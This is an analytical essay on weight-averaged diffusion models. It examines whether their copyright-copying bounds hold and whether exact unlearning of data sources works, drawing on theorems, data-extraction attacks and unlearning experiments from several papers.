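The geometric mean makes A about 24 times as likely as p₂ does, although its KL divergence from p₂ is only about 1.44 bits, which corresponds to a factor of 2^1.44, or 2.7. The divergence is an average, over images drawn from the geometric mean, of the base-2 logarithm of this ratio. The logarithm is 4.6 for A but −1.7 for C, which the geometric mean makes less likely than p₂ does. Vyas and colleagues' theorem that a KL bound limits the probability of individual outputs therefore applies only if the logarithm stays close to its average for nearly all outputs.

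The rescaled minimum does cap the probability of each image. Its maximum divergence from p₂ is 2.25 bits, so no image can be more than 4.8 times as likely as under p₂, and A reaches that limit. But a soup approximates an average of scores, which at best gives the geometric mean, not the minimum.

The geometric mean still makes A less likely than the mixture does, and adding specialists should lower its probability further. With one specialist like p₁ and eight like p₂, the geometric mean gives A a probability of about 0.023. This is a reason to expect less copying from a soup than from a combined model, but it depends on the probability each specialist gives the image.

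### The soup's proposition

Biggs and colleagues state in Proposition 2 of the final paper that an equal soup of two specialists trained on disjoint shards is ε-NAF "under certain conditions", with ε in place of k. Their proof combines the theorem about the geometric mean with their own Proposition 1, where they claim that a soup samples from that mean.

They give no value for ε, only that it depends on the two shards. Without a value, the statement has little content, because even a combined model that copies often can be a finite distance from a safe model. Vyas and colleagues do give a formula for the geometric mean:

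k ≤ −2 log₂ Z

where Z is the sum of the square roots before rescaling. In the three-image example, Z is 0.369 and the bound is 2.88 bits, twice the true divergence. Z measures how much the two models' outputs overlap, so the bound is weak when the specialists have little in common, as with Pokémon and animals. Biggs and colleagues do not estimate it for either Pokémon soup.

The proof also needs the Taylor approximation to hold. A soup can match an ensemble well on average and still differ from it on a prompt that brings out a memorized image, and the paper does not bound this approximation error. Finally, Proposition 1 does not hold for ordinary diffusion samplers, and a guarantee about copying needs a bound on the resulting error. Proposition 2 therefore doesn't establish that an actual soup satisfies a useful NAF bound.

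Vyas and colleagues also proposed a filter, because their exact constructions may be hard to compute for image generators. The filter draws an output from any model, including one trained on all the data, and rejects it if its probability under that model is more than 2ᵏ times its probability under either half's model. This bounds the maximum divergence, and the bound depends on both k and how often the filter accepts an output. However, the filter must keep all the models available and calculate probabilities under them, so it needs more memory and time than the soup.

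### Copying despite the bound

Meeting the NAF definition would not rule out copying either. Cohen (2026) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that NAF models can let users recover training data word for word.

One proof uses a prompt that contains only a work's ideas, which copyright does not protect. Suppose a training method stores each work under a description of its ideas and returns the work when given that description. After the data is split, only one model is trained on the work, and it returns the work with probability 1. The other model gives every output at least a tiny probability. Taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each output leaves zero for everything except the protected work, and rescaling raises the work's probability to 1. The geometric mean gives the same result, because the product of the two probabilities is also zero for every other output. This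 is consistent with the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, because their bound depends on the prompt and is very weak for this one.

In the other proof, k is small and the same for every prompt, but the user can ask many times. Cohen constructs a model that answers prompt number j with a coin toss, slightly biased towards the j-th bit of the training data. The safe model tosses a fair coin. With k = 0.1, the biased coin gives the correct bit about 53.6% of the time, so each answer reveals very little. A user who repeats each prompt and takes the majority answer can reconstruct the whole dataset with more than 99% probability.

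Both models are artificial, and Cohen concedes that NAF "may still provide useful protection in many natural settings". But he also discusses an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on real text-to-image models. They prompted a model repeatedly and kept the output most similar to a chosen work. In one test with the work's original caption, this raised the rate of infringing outputs from 0.40% to 13.64%. Cohen considers this good evidence of a weakness in the filter, though with some uncertainty, because the attackers tested a modified version.

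Cohen also reports a legal objection from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, who argue that NAF misunderstands the role of access in copyright law. Someone who copied a work cannot defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen agrees that this defence fails. If a model trained on a picture produces something substantially similar, the defendant had access to the picture through the model, whatever a safe model would have done. On his account, NAF can help only by making similar outputs rare.

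Vyas and colleagues write that their work "does not (and cannot) guarantee the absence of copyright infringement in all settings". They also leave aside whether training on protected works is lawful. The phrase "copyright protection guarantees" in the ECCV abstract therefore goes beyond both the theory it relies on and the Pokémon tests.

Cohen proposes a different guarantee, which covers users who would be unlikely to copy a work if the model had never trained on it. He proves that differentially private training provides this guarantee if at most one training item derives from each protected work. He thinks preparing such a dataset is feasible for tens of thousands of items, enough for some fine-tuning, but "hopeless" at the scale needed to pretrain a foundation model. A soup's specialist models could in principle be trained this way, but Biggs and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning.

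## Removing a data source from the average

Protection against copying matters to owners whose images stay in the model, but owners who withdraw their images want a model that carries no trace of them. Unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) set a strict standard, under which training on some data and then unlearning it must produce the same distribution of models as never training on it. They compare distributions because training is partly random, so two runs on the same data end with different weights.

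Meeting this standard does not control what the model draws. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish removing data from suppressing outputs. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and retrain, and the new model might still draw something like him, because generative models go beyond the exact contents of their training data. A filter could block pictures of Spiderman without changing the weights. Quality is a separate matter, since a model can score well whether or not it has forgotten anything.

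### Subtracting a specialist

To remove shard i, Biggs and colleagues subtract its specialist's share of the soup and rescale the rest:

w_new = (w_soup − kᵢwᵢ) / (1 − kᵢ)

With nine equal shards, each coefficient is 1/9. Subtracting w₉/9 from the soup leaves (w₁ + … + w₈)/9, and dividing by 8/9 gives (w₁ + … + w₈)/8, which is exactly the average of the other eight specialists. If a weight is 0.509 in the ninth specialist and averages 0.500 over the other eight, it is 0.501 in the soup, and the formula returns it to 0.500. Removing several shards gives the same result in any order.

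The formula requires the weights of the withdrawn specialist. A developer who has saved all nine specialists can instead average the remaining eight, which avoids rounding errors from the subtraction. If only the soup was saved, the developer has to train the withdrawn specialist again to subtract it. *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (Kuo, Setlur and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with language models to save storage. Retraining works only if the withdrawn data is still available and the second run reproduces the first exactly, with the same random seed, software and hardware.

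If an owner withdraws only part of a shard, Biggs and colleagues reset that shard's specialist model to the base checkpoint and fine-tune it on the remaining data. This takes three hours at their settings, while retraining the better-tuned combined model would take about a day.

The idea comes from SISA, a method Bourtoule and colleagues introduced for classifiers. SISA splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. When an example is withdrawn, SISA retrains only the model that used it. It also trains each model on its shard in slices and saves the weights before adding each slice, so retraining can restart from the last save made before the model saw the withdrawn example. Saving weights this way for a soup would shorten retraining when only part of a source is withdrawn.

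With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled a few removal requests 4.63 times faster than full retraining on one simple dataset and 2.45 times faster on another, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, it was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, though starting from pretrained models reduced that drop to about two points. *Diffusion Soup* also trains models separately, but it averages their weights instead of taking a vote.

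### Conditions for exact removal

The argument for exact removal is that the other eight specialists never trained on the withdrawn shard, so their average is the soup the developer would have made without it. The algebra is sound, but whether the removal is exact also depends on how the developer chose the data, trained the specialists and released the soup.

The largest gap in removal is the base checkpoint. The new soup is w₀ + (Δ₁ + … + Δ₈)/8, so the base weights w₀ remain in full. If Stable Diffusion 2.1 was pretrained on the withdrawn images, subtracting a specialist leaves that influence in place. Retraining the base is hardly practical. In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) cite a figure of roughly 150,000 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 2, compared with 24 for one specialist. When discussing copying, Biggs and colleagues suggest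 pretraining on a public set that needs no protection, which would also close the gap for removal, but they did not do this in their experiments. With an ordinary base checkpoint, a developer can promise to remove only what fine-tuning added.

Removal can fail in a similar way when the same image is in more than one shard. Biggs and colleagues retrieved the images for each subject separately, so a photograph of a woman with a handbag could rank high for both clothes and accessories. They report no check for such overlaps. If the photograph is in both shards, removing one specialist from the average leaves another that was trained on it. A developer could search for copies and near-copies before training and put all versions of an image in the same shard.

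Sorting by subject also spreads each owner's work across shards. A photographer who sells pictures of dogs, meals and cars may have images in three shards, and withdrawing them would mean retraining three specialists. Sorting by owner would avoid this. Bourtoule and colleagues group data by how likely its owners are to withdraw it, which leaves most shards undisturbed.

With greedy selection, a withdrawn shard can still influence the soup after its specialist is removed, because that specialist may have affected which others were selected. Kuo and colleagues similarly note that subtraction alone does not remove a model's influence when the merging method shares information between models. Biggs and colleagues give their formula for any coefficients and do not discuss this problem. A uniform soup avoids it. A greedy soup can be corrected by rerunning the selection on the remaining specialists,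 which requires generating and grading pictures but no training.

Every specialist must also start from the base checkpoint, as in *Diffusion Soup*. The iterative method from the previous section, which reduced copying, instead starts each round from the latest average. After the first round, all its models depend on all the shards, so removing a shard would mean restarting training.

Copies of the old soup are harder to deal with, because the formula makes a new model and cannot recall the old one. Releasing the new weights can even make matters worse. Anyone who has kept the old equal soup of nine can rearrange the removal formula:

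w₉ = 9w_soup − 8w_new

Apart from rounding error, this recovers the specialist trained on the withdrawn images at full strength, whereas the old soup contained its changes at only a ninth of their size. The theoretical paper *Forget Unlearning* (2022) proves more generally that an algorithm can satisfy a strict definition of unlearning and still expose deleted records in a later release. A developer can avoid this particular attack by keeping the weights private and offering the model only as an online service.

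Finally, owners may ask for deletion because of what the published model reveals, as when an artist finds her picture among its outputs. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) shows that SISA's guarantee fails in this situation. In its toy example, a dataset holds two copies of every item, randomly divided among three shards, and each model gives the right answer only for items it trained on. A majority vote is right only when the two copies fell into different shards, which happens for about two-thirds of the items. If someone deletes exactly those items, the vote is wrong on every item left. Retraining with a new random division would again get about two-thirds right, so SISA's deletion procedure and full retraining produce different models.

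The attack works because the published model reveals how the data was randomly divided. Gupta and colleagues note that deterministic methods withstand it, so a soup is safer if a fixed rule, such as one shard per owner, determines where each image goes. The specialists' weights still depend partly on the random order of training examples. As a general remedy, Gupta and colleagues propose using differential privacy to limit how much the published outputs reveal about the random choices. They concede that the guarantee is too weak to be useful in most realistic settings, although modest noise defeated their own attacks.

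Biggs and colleagues address separate training and partial withdrawal, but they do not check the remaining conditions. A developer could meet most of these with careful preparation, but not the ones that concern an existing base checkpoint or weights that are already public.

### What the removal tests measured

The main removal test started with the uniform soup of nine subject specialists and left out one at a time. At worst, Image Reward fell from 0.45 to 0.44, which Biggs and colleagues call a 1% drop, though it is about 2.2%. They name the removal of Clothes as the worst case, and that soup still beat the base checkpoint. Clothes had been the weakest specialist on TIFA, so a specialist's own score is a poor guide to what it adds to a soup. Some removals raised the TIFA score.

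Diffusion Soup also suggests reading its aesthetic experiment in reverse, as a test of removing data. Dropping three of the five shards, least attractive first, lowers the soup's TIFA score by only 0.1 points and does not lower its Image Reward. Dropping a fourth leaves a single specialist, which scores lower on both measures. This is the most favorable order because it keeps the most attractive photographs until the end. An owner could instead withdraw the most attractive set first, and the paper reports no result for that.

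Both tests measure how much quality the soup retains, not whether it forgets the removed data. Small losses are also expected, because removing one of nine equally weighted specialists changes each parameter by only an eighth of the difference between the soup and that specialist. The results also suggest that each shard added little of its own. The full soup scored 0.15 points higher on Image Reward than the base checkpoint, yet no single removal lowered the score by more than 0.01. Most of the gain probably came from something the shards had in common, such as the aesthetic filter that every image had passed.

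The only evidence that the soup lost an ability is a single illustration. For a prompt about a woman with a crocheted iPhone case, the soup without the Electronics specialist still drew a decent picture but lost details of the phone. The base checkpoint can draw phones, so there is no reason to expect them to disappear entirely. A systematic test would compare results before and after the removal on many prompts about electronics instead of the general captions.

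In *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025) trained a small diffusion model on handwritten digits, with one picture of a T-shirt making up 1% of the data, then tried to make the model forget the T-shirt. To test whether it had, they counted how often the T-shirt appeared in 30,720 generated pictures and computed its negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the picture is less probable under the model. They also retrained a model without the T-shirt for comparison.

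| Model | T-shirts generated | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.74% | 1.00 |
| Retrained without the T-shirt | 0% | 6.17 |
| Trained further on digits only | 0.04% | 1.19 |
| SISS, their own method | 0% | 8.09 |

Further training on digits almost stopped the model from generating the T-shirt, but the model still assigned it nearly the same probability as before, which the generated pictures alone would not have shown.

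Another missing test is membership inference, which means trying to tell whether an image was in the training data, for instance by checking whether the network removes noise from it unusually well. This would test the conditions that the algebra depends on, rather than the algebra itself. Alberti and colleagues cite earlier work that did this successfully on Stable Diffusion. For a soup, the tester would compare results on the withdrawn images with results on similar, unused images for the base checkpoint, the old soup and the new soup. If the withdrawn images still stood out in the new soup, the base checkpoint's results would help show whether pretraining or a duplicate was the cause.

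### Repairing a model afterwards

Most unlearning methods start from a model whose developer didn't plan for removing data. SISS (Subtracted Importance Sampled Scores) trains such a model further so that it gets better at removing noise from the images to keep and worse at removing it from the images to forget. It uses importance sampling to compute both effects in one pass through the network.

Training only on the forgetting half destroys the model. Alberti and colleagues tested SISS and the forgetting half alone on a model that generates celebrity faces. To measure forgetting, they partly covered a face with noise, had the model restore it, and scored how similar the result was to the original. SISS cut similarity from 0.87 to 0.36 and improved FID from 30.3 to 25.1. The forgetting half alone cut similarity to 0.02 but worsened FID to 334.3.

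On Stable Diffusion, SISS stopped the copying of a memorized image for nearly 90% of 45 prompts. A prompt counted as a success only if none of 16 final samples was a copy and image quality stayed acceptable throughout. To prepare, the researchers edited each prompt by hand until it produced some variety, generated 128 pictures, and sorted them into copies and others. In *Finding DoRI* (2025), 9 of 112 memorized images stayed in the model because the researchers could not assemble the sets that SISS needs.

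SISS also does not meet the standard of Bourtoule and colleagues. In the digit experiment, it made the T-shirt less probable than it was for a model retrained without the picture. *ReTrack* (2025) traces the forgetting in SISS to a heavily biased term in its loss and proposes an unbiased objective instead. SISS is still a common baseline, and *PIU* (2026) adapts it to remove people's identities from a face generator.

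Alberti and colleagues add that their method may not be legally sufficient for copyrighted images, because the unlearning process uses those images. Averaging the remaining specialists again removes a source without using the copyrighted images.

Other methods target a concept instead of particular images. *SPARE* (Mola, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) trains a small adapter so that the model responds to an unwanted prompt as the original would respond to a harmless substitute. The method can restrict the adapter to the weights that matter most for the concept, although the main benchmark run did not. Users can switch the adapter off to restore the original behaviour, which is convenient in a product but shows that the original weights still contain the concept. SPARE therefore suppresses outputs, which may satisfy someone who objects to a style or a likeness, but would not satisfy an owner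 who wants the influence of particular images removed.

Lee and colleagues studied what happens when such requests keep arriving. They used standard methods to erase 12 styles or objects from Stable Diffusion, one after another. The model soon lost unrelated abilities, and after 12 erasures it could no longer generate meaningful pictures. Each erasure had pushed the weights further from their original values. As one remedy, they erased each concept from a fresh copy of the original model, kept only the largest changes in each copy, and averaged the copies. Of the general-purpose remedies they tried, this one preserved other abilities best overall.

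Lee and colleagues call their work the first exploration of merging for unlearning in text-to-image generation. *Diffusion Soup* had used merging for that purpose more than a year earlier, so the claim holds only for merging models that have already unlearned something. *Diffusion Soup* removes a shard's influence by leaving the specialist trained on that shard out of the average, while Lee and colleagues add a model to the average for each request, one that has already unlearned the requested content.

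Dilution is therefore a problem for them. When they moved the weights gradually from the original model to one that had unlearned a concept, the concept stayed intact up to some threshold and then vanished abruptly. Averaging could bring the concept back if it shrinks the unlearning change too much. In a soup, by contrast, shrinking a specialist's changes makes its training images harder to reproduce.

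### Preparing shards or repairing later

Separate training gives a stronger form of removal, and the work it requires is easy to predict. Withdrawing a whole shard needs no training, and repeated withdrawals do not push the model steadily away from its base. The developer has to divide the data, check for duplicates and store the specialists in advance. The benefit is largest when removal requests are few and match the shard boundaries. Bourtoule and colleagues estimate that sharding stops saving time once there are about three times as many requests as shards. A developer who can wait could also collect many requests and retrain once.

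Smaller shards would suit individual data owners better. Biggs and colleagues say hundreds or thousands of models would be desirable for close control over the data's origins, but they averaged at most nine. Kuo and colleagues averaged far more language models. When they combined 200 models, each fine-tuned on a different author, the average answered questions about those authors no better than the model before fine-tuning. They recovered most of the loss by storing a mask for each author that selects the weights relevant to that author's questions. The masks help only when the software can identify which author a question concerns, and an image prompt seldom identifies a shard as clearly. Plain averaging worked better on other datasets, so how many image models can be averaged successfully is an open question.

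Withdrawals also affect the owners who stay. With fewer specialists, each remaining one has a larger weight in the soup, so dilution gives its training images less protection from being reproduced. In the soup of two Pokémon models, removing one half of the pictures would leave the other specialist undiluted, and that specialist reproduces some of its training images.

Repair is the only choice for a model already trained on pooled data, which includes almost every base checkpoint. It can also target one image or one concept without any record of shards. However, tests provide only evidence of removal, not a guarantee, and the developer has to check for damage to everything else. For images that the base checkpoint may have seen, a developer could drop the specialist and then repair the soup. The repaired model would no longer be an exact average, so any later withdrawal should start from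 the saved specialists and then repeat the repair.
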